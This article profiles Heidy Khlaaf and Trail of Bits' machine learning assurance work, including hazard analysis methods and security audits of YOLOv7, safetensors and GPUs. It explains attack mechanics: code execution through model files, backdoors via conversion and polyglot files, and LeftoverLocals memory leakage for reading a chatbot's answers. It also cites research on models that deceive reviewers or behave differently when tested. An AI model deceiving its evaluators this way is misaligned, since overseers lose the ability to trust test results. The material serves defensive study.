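# Heidy Khlaaf and the AI/ML assurance practice at Trail of Bits

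## Khlaaf's role at Trail of Bits and the safety engineering behind it

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who evaluates software in systems whose failure can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear power plants and self-driving vehicles. She directed the machine learning assurance practice at Trail of Bits, a US cybersecurity company, from at least early 2023 until sometime in 2024. Assurance here means confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. Engineers in older industries have procedures for reaching that confidence, and in most of her work on AI, Khlaaf tries to apply those procedures without losing their rigor.

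She trained in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. According to GitHub's *Leader spotlight* (2019), during her doctorate at University College London she worked, partly with Microsoft Research, on T2, a tool that automatically checks temporal properties. These are statements about a program's behaviour over time, such as that it never divides by zero or that every request eventually gets an answer. The AI Now Institute, the policy research organisation she joined after Trail of Bits, says she won awards for the first automated algorithm to verify specifications in CTL*, an expressive logic for temporal properties.

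By March 2019 Khlaaf was a research consultant at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. There she evaluated autonomous systems, drones, large nuclear plants, avionics and medical devices, and contributed to standards. She also worked on TIGARS, a project on how existing assurance methods would have to change to cover self-driving road vehicles. She then worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a language model that writes computer code.

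### The practice at Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits was founded in 2012. Its staff take software apart to find flaws an attacker could exploit, work on cryptography and malware, and build security tools. In a presentation for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, the company reported 120 employees and more than 500 projects.

Trail of Bits announced the new practice on 14 March 2023 in a blog post, *We need a new way to measure AI security*. Khlaaf had joined by 7 March, the date on her white paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which the company published. She was still there on 10 March 2024, when she appeared in TechCrunch's *Women in AI* (2024). By December 2024 the AI Now Institute's staff biography, *Heidy Khlaaf*, listed her as chief AI scientist, so she left Trail of Bits between those dates.

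In the IARPA presentation, the company listed three people under the practice: Khlaaf as engineering director, Michael Brown as principal researcher and Kelly Kaoudis as senior research engineer. Brown's background was in security research. He had built and assessed cybersecurity tools, some of them AI-driven, mainly for the US Department of Defense, according to *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a July 2023 submission by Brown and Khlaaf to the White House science office. The team's stated mission was to classify failures that directly affect a model's performance and to identify new hazards to the pipelines that build and run AI in mission-critical applications.

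In its launch post, Trail of Bits promised to evaluate AI systems for risk and safety problems. It also promised a framework that auditors, developers and others could use to assess risks and decide what safeguards a system needs, and cybersecurity-focused benchmarks for future models. The company named no staff, clients or deadlines. It attributed the accompanying white paper to "our ML assurance team", though Khlaaf is the paper's only named author.

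### Ideas from safety engineering

In her white paper, Khlaaf defined safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, meaning people, nature or property, and security as preventing hostile agents or conditions in the environment from harming the system. A safety failure doesn't require an attacker. For example, a self-driving car could accelerate out of control because a calculation returned "not a number". Someone who breaks into the car's software could cause the same failure, and a safety engineer would then treat the attack as another source of hazard.

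A system can also be unsafe while doing what its designers asked. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, which it could meet by cutting across traffic. A separate safety requirement therefore forbids crossing a lane boundary when this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers derive such safety requirements by asking what harm the system could do even if it worked as specified.

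How engineers then gain confidence in the system depends on how it fails. Hardware often fails at random, as when radiation damages a component or a part wears out. Engineers can count these failures and calculate the average time between them. Software failures are systematic. If two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment, the flaw is in the design, and every copy of the program has it. Engineers can remove the flaw only by changing the design, not by replacing one copy with another, and counting random failures reveals little about where it is.

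To set safety targets, engineers first carry out a hazard analysis, which identifies the conditions that could lead the system to cause harm, and decide how much risk is tolerable. Where a hazard needs reducing, they add a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail when needed. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a shutdown function at level 1 may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. At level 4, the strictest, the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

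Nobody can measure figures like that for software by waiting for parts to wear out. The established substitute, which British engineers in particular call "production excellence", is to require more rigorous techniques for specifying, writing and checking the program as the level rises. Standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles set out these techniques. Good process is only half of the justification. Khlaaf described a second stage, independent assessment, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a June 2023 submission to a US telecommunications agency. In this stage, someone separate from the developer thoroughly examines the finished device or its software.

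Both stages contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body, to include one in their application to sell the device. A manufacturer might claim that its pump is acceptably safe for giving painkillers on a hospital ward. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that no single software fault can cause an overdose and that an alarm sounds when the line is blocked, and support each one with test results and design records. The regulator then decides whether the argument holds. The argument depends on the stated use, because evidence about a hospital ward may not apply to a pump that a patient takes home.

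All of this assumes that engineers know roughly what their system can do and how it might fail. With a machine learning model, they design the learning procedure but the behaviour comes from the data, so both are harder to know. Khlaaf had already run into this difficulty at OpenAI.

### The Codex hazard analysis

OpenAI made Codex by further training one of its GPT language models on public code from GitHub. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) sets out the method Khlaaf and her colleagues had used at OpenAI to look for technical, social, political and economic hazards in deploying such a model. Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin were the primary authors, with three OpenAI colleagues.

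The team tested Codex's capabilities before assessing its risks, and conceded that this order might look backwards. They did so because an ordinary risk assessment implicitly relies on knowledge of the system's capacities, limits and failure modes. Engineers have that knowledge for a bridge or a braking system, but nobody had it for Codex, so the team had to produce it first.

Existing measures did little to capture how demanding a request was. Cyclomatic complexity, for instance, counts the independent paths through the resulting program. Khlaaf and colleagues instead graded the request itself, using attributes borrowed from formal specification. One was the level of abstraction, since a request that states only the intent of a whole system is harder than one that describes a single function. Others concerned the reasoning a task requires, such as tracking variables that depend on each other,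 enforcing temporal properties, coordinating concurrent processes, and preventing secret inputs from influencing public outputs.

Codex did well on small, familiar tasks. Its results were encouraging on problems with two or three related variables and poor on those with four or more. It could follow a rule such as "no division by zero" in short programs, but it produced wrong code or none when requests were more complex and unusual. It failed every time it tried to write concurrent code that needed correct synchronisation. Codex was good at routine code for building machine learning models, which the team noted could speed up that work. It was largely unable to design software across several modules, and changing one word in a request could affect whether its answer was right.

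These findings are qualitative. The paper reports no success rates and no trial of human programmers on the same tasks, although its stated aim was to judge models relative to human ability. The team acknowledged as a limitation that classifying the outputs took considerable effort from a human expert. The results describe a model from 2021 and are no guide to what current systems can do. Their purpose was to supply a baseline for the risk assessment.

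For that assessment the team searched for hazards under broad headings: applications, alignment (whether the model acts as its user intends), system design, law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The results ranged from biased code to programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its output, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Each hazard then received a severity category from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency class from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The scheme came from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, but Khlaaf and colleagues widened the severity definitions to take in harms such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination. Severity and frequency together form a Hazard Risk Index, a code that determines what should happen next:

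| Hazard Risk Index | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable once managers have reviewed the risk |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable, no review needed |

The team used the capability tests to assign hazards a frequency class. One sample hazard was that Codex might help hostile groups build aerospace or weapons systems. The harm would be catastrophic, but the team rated it improbable because the tests had shown that Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. The combined rating was 1E. A more capable model would need a new rating, so the team wanted the tests repeated throughout the product's life.

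Two other sample hazards were biased code and the model's tendency to add more bugs when a user's code already had some. Both were initially rated 2B, which meant stopping operations under the team's criteria. The proposed controls for bias included usage policies, blocked outputs and better-curated data, and those for bugs included automatic code analysis and targeted training. The controls lowered both ratings to 2C, which meant upper management still had to decide whether to accept the risk.

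Those reductions are uncertain, because Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the effect of each control on the index was still an open question, and they often had no numerical data for the probabilities. The scoring could also be loose. In the weapons example, limits on the rate of requests and on generating helper functions moved the rating from 1E to 3E. That is a fall in severity, though a cap on requests would more naturally make the harm rarer than milder, and both codes lead to the same decision. The table was a simplified illustration, and it is useful because it shows each judgement clearly enough for someone to dispute it.

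The AI Now Institute goes much further in its biography of Khlaaf, calling the framework "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs". It names no lab and offers no evidence. There is good evidence that one lab used it. OpenAI applied the analysis to Codex and summarised it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Khlaaf and her many co-authors hoped to encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in large machine learning projects. Evidence of wider use is thin. In March 2023, eight months after the full framework appeared, Khlaaf wrote that there had been little work in the AI community to adapt techniques from system safety engineering, and her own paper was one of the three examples she cited.

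Labs may have adopted it since, but outsiders would have trouble confirming this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that no mechanism yet exists for confirming that AI companies' safety claims are accurate. Finding that a lab tests capabilities before it judges risks would not be enough, because the lab could have arrived at that order independently and could be following it without the severity categories or the index. For now, the claim is an employer's description of one of its staff.

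Khlaaf identified a more practical weakness in the framework, writing in the white paper that it was unclear how to carry out such an assessment across many applications, especially for general models such as GPT-3 or Claude. The 2022 list of hazard sources was too general to guide a systematic search. It included "applications", for example, but gave assessors no procedure for examining a hospital's use of a model and then a bank's, or for telling when the search was complete. In the white paper, she tried to supply such a procedure by specifying the conditions of use before looking for hazards.

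## How her 2023 method assesses the risk of an AI system

The March 2023 white paper, posted to the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026, is a position paper. It contains a procedure for assessing an AI system's risk in a stated use, a template for recording the results and a few sample entries. Khlaaf reports no trial of the procedure on a real system. She begins the paper by explaining why she thinks the AI field's existing substitutes for such a procedure fail.

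Value alignment means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that this match is a system requirement, like the self-driving car's need to reach the correct lane, so achieving it doesn't make a system safe. She says developers "abdicate safety" when they equate it with alignment, though many AI researchers treat safety as largely a matter of alignment.

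She also objects to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the parts or steps of a system and work out how each could fail and what would follow. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) made FMEA part of a framework for companies that audit their own algorithms. Khlaaf argues that FMEA is meant for hardware, where engineers understand what each part does and can count its breakdowns, whereas a model's failures are systematic. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it misses harm that arises when parts that each work correctly interact. She suspects that the term "software FMEA" misled people, since it usually refers to work on programmable controllers and similar low-level devices.

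AI developers had borrowed threat scoring and red teaming from cybersecurity. Threat scores rate individual vulnerabilities, often subjectively, and reveal little about flaws in a design. In a security red-team exercise, specialists stage an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it. Khlaaf considers this a form of stress testing, which can uncover hazards but doesn't measure how well a system withstands attackers. She would keep threat modelling as one part of a larger safety assessment.

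### From operating domain to risk score

Her procedure starts with the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which designers intend a system to work properly. The idea comes from self-driving vehicles, and Khlaaf proposes writing an ODD for any AI system. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, so evidence from the highway doesn't justify using it elsewhere.

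Assessors first fix the application and choose a level of the system to examine, such as its architecture or its code. A model with several intended uses needs a separate assessment for each. They then work through five categories:

| ODD category | What it covers | Sample entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application/domain | The field of use | Human health, law, finance |
| Users/agents | People who use, build, supervise or supply data to the system, or whom it affects | End user, data subject, data labeller |
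| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises | Training data, source code, interface |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that expose people to discrimination | Race, age, disability |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, computing power, staff |

Under users, Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", because developers often cite human oversight as a safeguard without explaining what the human should do.

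Assessors must consider every category, including those that look harmless, and ask what hazards their combinations could create. One sample entry combines marketing, a worker who helps fine-tune a model, training data and gender identity. The worker has to handle material that promotes hate crimes against people of their gender identity, and could suffer lasting mental illness. An assessor who thought only about the product's customers would miss this hazard.

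The search could be very long. Khlaaf lists eight kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for one application, not counting vectors. She gives no rule for discarding pointless combinations or deciding when to stop. Still, a reviewer can see from the categories what an assessor left out, which was hard with the broad headings of the Codex analysis.

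Each hazard then receives a Hazard Risk Index, as in the Codex analysis. The number in the code gives the severity:

| Category | Harm |
| --- | --- |
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, major loss of systems or assets, or serious environmental damage that nobody can reverse |
| 2, critical | Manipulation, radicalisation, incitement or discrimination that may injure people mentally or physically; consequential errors for many people; considerable loss of assets; serious but reversible environmental damage |
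| 3, major | Injury or consequential error for a few people, moderate loss of assets, or reversible environmental damage |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm, and negligible losses or environmental damage |

Between A and E, the frequency letters stand for probable (B), occasional (C) and remote (D). (In her grid of codes, Khlaaf calls categories 3 and 4 "marginal" and "negligible" instead.)

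She filled in one row of the template, for a neural network that looks for skin cancer in images:

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| ID | H1 |
| Hazard source | Design: model training |
| Hazard description | The training data fails to identify or represent some groups properly |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application/domain | Human health |
| Users/agents | End user |
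| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Potential effects | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign |
| Hazard Risk Index | 2B |
| Recommended mitigations | Blank |
| Index after mitigation | Blank |

The code 2B means critical and probable. Under the decision rules in the Codex analysis, the operator would have to stop using the classifier and fix the problem immediately. Khlaaf doesn't explain why she chose 2 or B. The 2 fits her definition of critical, which includes discrimination that may lead to physical harm. But a missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1. A rating of 1B wouldn't change the outcome here, since it also means stopping.

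The frequency letter can change the decision. In another example, a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. Khlaaf rates this hazard critical and occasional, which makes it 2C, although she doesn't write out the code. At 2C, upper management may accept the risk and keep the model running. The earlier hazard is equally severe but one step more frequent, which is enough to require a shutdown.

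After scoring a hazard, assessors propose mitigations, which become safety requirements for the system. They then score the hazard again and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf describes these steps but doesn't demonstrate them, leaving the last two columns of her template empty. For the classifier, an assessor might suggest collecting more images of dark skin, or barring the tool from use on patients whom the training data doesn't represent. Assessors would need to measure the error rate on those patients to know whether more images had changed the score from 2B to 2C.

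### The missing likelihoods

Khlaaf says that determining likelihood is outside the scope of her paper and needs new techniques, from machine learning to social science. The index can't work without a frequency, so its most important input depends on the assessor's judgement.

Her figures show how loose that judgement can be. In the bias example, "occasional" means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10, or an event that will occur several times. She doesn't say whether this is the probability per request, per user or over the system's lifetime. At one in 1,000 per request, a language model that answered a million requests a day would give 1,000 biased answers daily, which few people would call occasional. Severity also depends on scale, because errors are rated critical if they affect many people and major if they affect a few. Yet none of the five ODD categories records how many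 people use the system. Assessors could add a category for this, as Khlaaf invites them to do, and it would probably improve the ratings more than listing users or assets in greater detail.

Practitioners in companies have the same trouble. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist said of these risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". The largest developers haven't solved the problem either. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that companies' frameworks for managing severe AI risks typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power, though some contain basic risk matrices.

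Engineers can also reduce risk without estimating probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies for doing so, such as building a system stronger than it needs to be, making it fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. A hospital could have a dermatologist examine every lesion the classifier labels benign. This would protect patients even if nobody knew the error rate, but the assessor would still have no probability letter for the index.

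### Models with no fixed use

An ODD suits a skin-cancer classifier better than a chatbot sold for almost any purpose. Khlaaf argues that such a chatbot is impossible to assess because it has no defined domain. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard procedure for "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

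Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, favour assessing the general model directly. They want developers to identify its foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and to have red teams search it for dangerous capabilities. This makes sense because a statement that the model is for drafting emails won't deter someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Separate assessments of each application might miss the risk that one flaw could cause simultaneous failures in hospitals, banks and courts that all build on the same model. The developer may also have information and access that a hospital lacks.

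Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree with Khlaaf that a general model's hazards depend on its use. But they point out that a model supporting many applications faces more demands than any single application does, so it should have stronger assurance, even though this is harder to obtain.

The US aviation certification rules Khlaaf cites also cover engines and propellers, so regulators can approve an engine separately and still examine the aircraft that uses it. Her aviation comparison therefore doesn't settle the matter in her favour. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division for AI. Their safety case connects an argument about a general model's capabilities and safeguards to arguments about the wider system and its ethical and social effects.

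Habli and colleagues do support her on one point. Developers may describe a dangerous capability, such as helping a non-expert create a known biological threat, as a property of the model alone, but harm follows only if that person is hostile and has the necessary resources. So even a test of the bare model assumes a user and a setting, which the testers should write down. Developers need such tests to deal with misuse and shared flaws, but a hospital would still have to find out whether the model works on its own patients.

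### Misaligned goals as a hazard

Alignment researchers can answer Khlaaf that a wrongly learned goal is a hazard by her own definitions, because it can lead a system to cause harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a case in which training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The model appears aligned, then takes harmful actions that nobody requested. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the chance of occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

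A hazard like this would also undermine an ODD-based assessment, because assessors assume that a system will behave the same way in use as it did when tested under its stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently in them, so a system that does well in testing might not do as well in use. They also found that several developers added misalignment to their safety frameworks in 2025.

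Khlaaf is right that alignment isn't enough for safety. The people who built the skin-cancer classifier may have wanted only to help patients, and it could still miss cancers because of its training images. Her further claim that alignment isn't even a subset of safety is harder to defend, because her definition of safety covers failures that arise while a system is trying to meet its intent, and a wrongly learned goal is one of these. The Codex analysis had already listed alignment as a source of hazards, and the white paper allows assessors to add alignment properties to an ODD.

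### FMEA, STPA and red teaming

The case against FMEA is strongest when analysts apply it to the inside of a model. A researcher whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries. But FMEA can also examine a process, and other interviewees suggested using it on the steps of building a model, from collecting and annotating data to deployment. For example, annotators can mislabel images of skin lesions, and listing that failure is useful even if nobody knows how often it happens.

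In FMEA, analysts score severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. It also shares a weakness with Khlaaf's index, because a likelihood score of 7 for a machine learning model is no easier to justify than a B in her index. More importantly, FMEA starts from something failing, whereas Khlaaf looks for harm that a system could do even when it works as specified.

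Later versions of FMEA are broader. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents "AI-FMEA", which includes poor training data, changes in outside tools, unclear lines of responsibility and people's tendency to trust automated answers. AI-FMEA covers much of what Khlaaf said FMEA neglected, but it differs greatly from the hardware technique she criticised.

She calls techniques like system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) necessary for studying how parts of a system interact. Analysts using STPA begin with the losses they want to prevent. They map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controller receives. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe if taken wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all, and work out why that might happen. With the skin-cancer classifier, one control action could be referring a patient to a specialist. Failing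 to refer a patient who has cancer would be unsafe, and the cause might be poor training data or a clinic that closes the case whenever the software finds nothing.

STPA doesn't use likelihoods, so it avoids the gap in Khlaaf's method but doesn't rank risks for managers. Evidence that it works on machine learning is still limited. The practitioners in the interview study thought both STPA and FMEA would add useful structure, but they had no expertise in safety engineering and had heard each technique explained for about five minutes. They also doubted that either would work for a system with no defined application, a problem Khlaaf also raises about general models. Since then, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) has applied both techniques to the development of a text-to-image model, and *RL-STPA* (2026) has adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from rewards.

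Khlaaf's view of how the term "red teaming" should be used did not prevail. Barrett and colleagues recommend red teaming for general models, and Bengio and colleagues define it broadly as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential misuse. Her concern about false assurance was sound, though, because results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and which tools the model can use, and a team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low.

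### Operating domains in later work

Researchers have continued to develop ODDs, mostly for vehicles and other machines. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, write them in a configuration language, using a car as their example. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) extends the idea to farming and uses the results of hazard analysis to revise the ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites similar work on aviation and shipping. This work shows interest in the concept, which Khlaaf borrowed from self-driving cars and also recommended to governments, but it isn't evidence that anyone has adopted her five categories.

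Most AI companies' frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cohere, a developer of language models, comes closer to Khlaaf's position. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context and adapts some safeguards to the system and its use.

Some of the vehicle research is also more exact than Khlaaf's taxonomy, which is better suited to finding hazards than to marking where safe operation ends. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses hazard analysis to set numerical limits on conditions such as fog, lighting, sun angle and speed, which a computer can check while the vehicle is moving. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise expect a system to detect when it has left its permitted domain and disengage. A classifier can't do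 that with the labels "human health", "end user" and "race". It would need limits on things it could measure, such as image quality or the range of skin tones in its training data.

Even precise limits may not be enough. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in terms of roads, signs and weather, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may differ from those that are hard for the network. In their example, an image-recognition model mistakes street art on a building for a bus. They warn that testing a model only against a human description could create false confidence. They suggest probing the model to find where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this would be. For the skin-cancer classifier, probing would mean finding out which images the software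 misclassifies before deciding which patients it is safe for.

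## How the team audited machine learning software and GPUs

The audits that Khlaaf's team published mostly show threat modelling, in which engineers work out who could attack a system and how. This was one part of the safety assessment she wanted. In 2023 the team reviewed YOLOv7, a popular program for recognising objects in images. That year it also discovered that some graphics processors leak data, which could let an attacker read a chatbot's answers.

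### The YOLOv7 threat model

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of neural networks that find and label objects quickly enough for live video. Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan published the code for version 7 with an academic paper, and other developers have made more than 3,000 copies to adapt. In a November 2023 blog post, *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, Trail of Bits noted that people were using YOLO in robots, self-driving vehicles and factories, although academic prototypes aren't meant for such work.

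*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of the YOLOv7 audit. Khlaaf is one of the nine people who prepared it, but it doesn't specify who did which part. Two consultants built the threat model between 30 May and 2 June 2023, and two others reviewed the code between 7 and 16 June. Each stage took two engineer-weeks.

The first pair read the YOLO papers, documentation and code, and listed every kind of data that enters or leaves the system, such as images, video, model files and configuration files. They divided the system and its surroundings into trust zones, including the public internet, the network where a model trains and the YOLO scripts themselves. For each data flow between zones, they noted the type of connection and whether anything checks who is at the other end. Training images, for example, arrive from the internet with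 no such check.

They then listed six kinds of people who could attack the system or whom an attacker could exploit. These ranged from an ordinary user of a finished model to a contributor with control over YOLO's source code. Matching people to the parts they could reach produced scenarios under three main threats:

| Threat | Scenarios | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset compromise | 6 | The web address of a source of training images expires, and an attacker takes it over and alters the images |
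| Host compromise | 3 | An attacker hides malicious code in a library that YOLO uses, and gains control of the machine |
| YOLO process compromise | 4 | An attacker supplies a malformed image that exploits a flaw in the YOLO scripts |

That makes 13 scenarios, although Trail of Bits gave the total as twelve in its blog post.

### What the code review found

The second pair of consultants used the scenarios to decide which code to read most closely. They concentrated on the parts that read configuration files, download datasets and pass images to a deployed model. They also ran Semgrep and CodeQL, tools that search source code for risky patterns. Trail of Bits had written its own Semgrep rules for common mistakes with machine learning libraries, and these caught one of the security issues. The consultants didn't have time to check whether the code for the neural networks matched the published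 papers.

They reported 12 issues: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. Trail of Bits' library page, *YOLOv7* (2023), has the same figures. The blog post gives 11 vulnerabilities in its opening summary but 12 issues further down, and it counts three medium-severity findings instead of two. The full report's figures are more reliable because it lists every issue with its rating. The count of 11 may leave out the informational issue, which was the project's lack of proper tests.

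One high-severity issue concerned configuration files. YOLOv7 reads a neural network's layout from a text file and passes text from it to a Python function that executes it as code. An attacker can replace a layer's settings with a command, which runs when the victim starts training. Developers often download these files from other people's websites. A careful reader could spot the command in the file, but an attacker can also hide it inside a pretrained model, where it is much harder to see. Trail of Bits proposed writing the layouts as ordinary program code so that YOLOv7 would no longer execute text from a file.

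YOLOv7's model files are dangerous for a similar reason. They are saved as pickle files, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include any code. An attacker could write a file that sends the victim's login details to a server and then loads the model normally, so nothing looks wrong. Trail of Bits already had a tool for analyzing pickle files, called Fickling, and the reviewers suggested using it to check files before loading them. For the longer term, they recommended a format that can't run code.

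Another issue, rated medium, arises when developers convert a model for deployment. The conversion tool runs the model on a sample input and records the operations it performs, a process called tracing. If the model branches depending on its input, the recording includes only the branch the sample took. YOLOv7 has many features that tracing doesn't capture accurately. The reviewers confirmed the problem by finding an input for which the original and converted models gave different outputs.

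Crighton and colleagues treated this difference as a way to create a backdoor, because someone could publish a model that misbehaves only after conversion. The difference could also cause harm without an attacker. A developer might measure the original model's accuracy and then install the converted one in a vehicle, where it could systematically miss objects that the original detected.

### The verdict and the maintainers' silence

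Crighton and colleagues concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical applications, or ones that need high availability, such as autonomous vehicles. In the blog post, Trail of Bits described it as unsuitable for "mission-critical" applications. The reviewers' main reasons were that YOLOv7 checked outside data poorly and unnecessarily used functions that can run arbitrary commands. It also had no unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, so more flaws were likely. In one case, a malformed image could make the program divide by zero and stop.

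The reviewers rated the five most severe issues as the most difficult to exploit. On Trail of Bits' scale, that means an attacker needs privileged access, may need complex technical knowledge, or must first find another weakness. The reviewers still considered the risk unacceptable for critical systems, because a successful attacker could run code on the victim's machine. They assessed the quality of the code but didn't measure how reliably YOLOv7 detects pedestrians.

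Trail of Bits first wrote to the maintainers on 24 May 2023, inviting them to take part. It wrote again in June, when the review began, and in July, when it had findings to discuss. On 26 July it gave formal notice that it would publish on 21 August. It never received a reply. On 15 November it published the blog post and filed the issues, all still unfixed, on the project's public page. It advised anyone already using YOLOv7 to stop end users from supplying their own datasets, model files or configuration files.

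### The safetensors audit

The reviewers recommended safetensors as one replacement for pickle. The format stores a model's numbers without any code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, maintains its software library. Khlaaf's team had audited that library in March 2023, the week after the practice launched. Hugging Face ordered the audit together with EleutherAI, a research group, and Stability AI, which develops image generators.

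*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), which Khlaaf wrote with three co-authors, lists ten issues, none of high severity. The most notable was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. An attacker could attach a second model in another format, so that one program would load a harmless model and another a backdoored one from the same file. The auditors built working examples that were also valid PDF or ZIP files.

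A month after Hugging Face received the draft, the auditors counted nine of the ten issues as resolved, and the library now rejected files with extra data. Hugging Face had also fixed the tenth, but reversed the change because it broke compatibility with models from other software. The auditors sometimes counted an issue as resolved when Hugging Face had only warned users about it. For example, the tool for converting older model files could run malicious code, and Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

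EleutherAI announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. "Safe" is too strong for one week's work by two consultants, who cautioned that their list of flaws shouldn't be considered complete. But the audit helped the three organisations move towards making safetensors their default format. The project has since joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The contrast with YOLOv7 is probably largely because Hugging Face had helped commission the safetensors audit, whereas the YOLOv7 maintainers hadn't asked for theirs.

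### How GPUs leaked data

Tyler Sorensen, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, joined the practice as a security researcher in summer 2023. That summer he discovered LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs). Trail of Bits made the flaw public in a blog post, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which credits him with the discovery. Sorensen and Khlaaf adapted the post into a paper, also titled *LeftoverLocals* (2024).

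A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to running neural networks. Its processing cores work in groups called compute units. Each unit has a small, fast area of storage called local memory, where a program keeps values it needs repeatedly. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5 MB in total.

Programs use a GPU by sending it a series of short tasks called kernels. If two users share a GPU, it generally finishes a kernel for one before starting one for the other. The flawed GPUs didn't reliably clear local memory in between, so the second user's kernel could read data the first had left there. Operating systems normally stop one program from reading another's memory, but that protection didn't cover local memory on these GPUs.

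To test a device, Sorensen and Khlaaf ran two programs on it. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, such as 123, while the other repeatedly copied out whatever local memory contained when it ran. If the second program could reliably find the number, the device was vulnerable. Code that steals data this way can be less than ten lines long and needs no special privileges.

On the RX 7900 XT, the leak was about 5.5 MB per kernel. Multiplying 84 by 64 KB gives 5.5 million bytes, so this was all of local memory. The language model in the demonstration had 33 layers, and the attacker could read local memory after each one, for a total of about 181 MB per query. "Query" here seems to mean one pass through the network, which produces a single token (a word or piece of a word).

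### Rebuilding a chatbot's answer

In the demonstration, the victim chatted with WizardLM 7B, a freely available language model, using llama.cpp, a program for running such models on one's own computer. The attacker, running a separate program on the same machine, first needed to identify the model. In each layer, the GPU multiplies the model's weights, the numbers set during training, by the data passing through. The leak exposed about 2.5 MB of weights per layer, or around 80 MB in total. An attacker could compare these fragments with public models and download the match. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed this comparison would be straightforward.

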